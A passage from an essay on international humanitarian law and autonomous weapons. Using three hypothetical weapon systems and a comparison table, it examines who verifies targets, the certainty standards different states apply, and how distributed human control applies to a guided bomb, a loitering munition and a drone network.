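- **Let the machine make the judgement.** There is near-universal agreement that current AI can't do this adequately for proportionality.
- **Program the machine to break off** whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids the judgement but makes the weapon less useful.

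The first or third option could protect the children in the school yard, but only if the munition can detect them. A munition that senses only radar signals would need another sensor or a separate observer.

Sari says that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires a person's involvement if that person can do so more reliably than a machine, other things being equal. But Sari would also allow a machine to do all four parts of verification if it is reliable enough and involving a person would sacrifice too much military advantage. States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Under Norway's manual, the target must be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". An engineer has to turn one of these standards into a number, and the choice could affect how many civilian vehicles the weapon attacks.

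The ICRC could answer Sari that, in the submarine case, users may be able to judge every possible target before activation because they have good grounds to believe that nothing civilian will match the target profile. This answer fails if unfamiliar objects can enter the area, in which case Sari is right that some verification remains to be done after launch.

### Four questions for three weapons

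The same questions can test how much the distributed view explains in particular cases, such as these three hypothetical ones. In the first, a bomb without a data link strikes a building that staff last photographed six hours earlier. In the second, a drone watches two square kilometres until the launch of a loitering munition, which then searches the area for armoured vehicles for ten minutes. In the third, a network of drones, software and munitions searches a province for rocket launchers for three days.

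| Question | Guided bomb | Loitering munition | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | A commander chose the building | A commander chose the type and area, and the munition picks the vehicle | Staff chose the class, and the machines pick the vehicle |
| On what information? | A target folder and an estimate of civilian harm | Recent video, test results and the munition's sensor | A target profile, a traffic forecast and labels that machines pass to one another |
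| How old is it at impact? | Six hours | Up to ten minutes for the video, seconds for the sensor | Up to three days for the forecast, seconds or longer for the labels |
| Who can stop the attack? | Headquarters until release, then nobody | The crew, while the data link works | Several operators, each for part of the network |

In the case of the bomb, someone who looked only at the pilot would miss the people who chose the building and estimated the harm. The distributed view includes them, and it also makes the main weakness, the six-hour-old image, easier to see. A newer image before take-off would improve control more than closer attention from the pilot in the last 40 seconds.

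The two views differ least on the loitering munition. Ten minutes is arguably not "long before" the attack, and Article 36 accepts several strikes in a single attack if the limits are tight enough for someone to judge it. Amoroso and Tamburrini might still object, because the munition loiters and nobody approves the vehicle it strikes. The distributed view correctly treats drawing the two square kilometres as a major decision about the use of force, but that leaves the question of what happens if a bus drives in after five minutes. If the crew can see the bus and abort, there is a good case that people control the attack. If the munition sends no picture, the case depends on how confident they can be that no bus will come.

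In the case of the network, the distributed view helps investigators find out who made which decision. They could question the engineer who built the profile, the officer who set the required confidence for a match, and the commander who approved its use for three days. The view becomes an excuse when a military gives these names after being asked who chose a particular lorry that the network mistook for a launcher. Nobody chose that lorry or compared the danger to the people beside it with the gain from destroying it. Three days of scattered strikes would also be hard to treat as one attack with defined limits, so the military advantage of each strike would usually have to be judged separately.

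Having several operators who can each intervene helps little unless someone can withdraw a wrong label from every connected system, as in the airfield example.

A commander could improve control by approving the hunt for one hour at a time, using new information about civilians for each approval. At the illustrative rate of 5 per cent an hour, the chance that the latest judgement about a given place no longer holds would never exceed 5 per cent, compared with 98 per cent after three days without a new judgement. Someone would still have to judge each target where civilians might be nearby. If staff can't check a whole province every hour, the commander can limit the search to an area they can.
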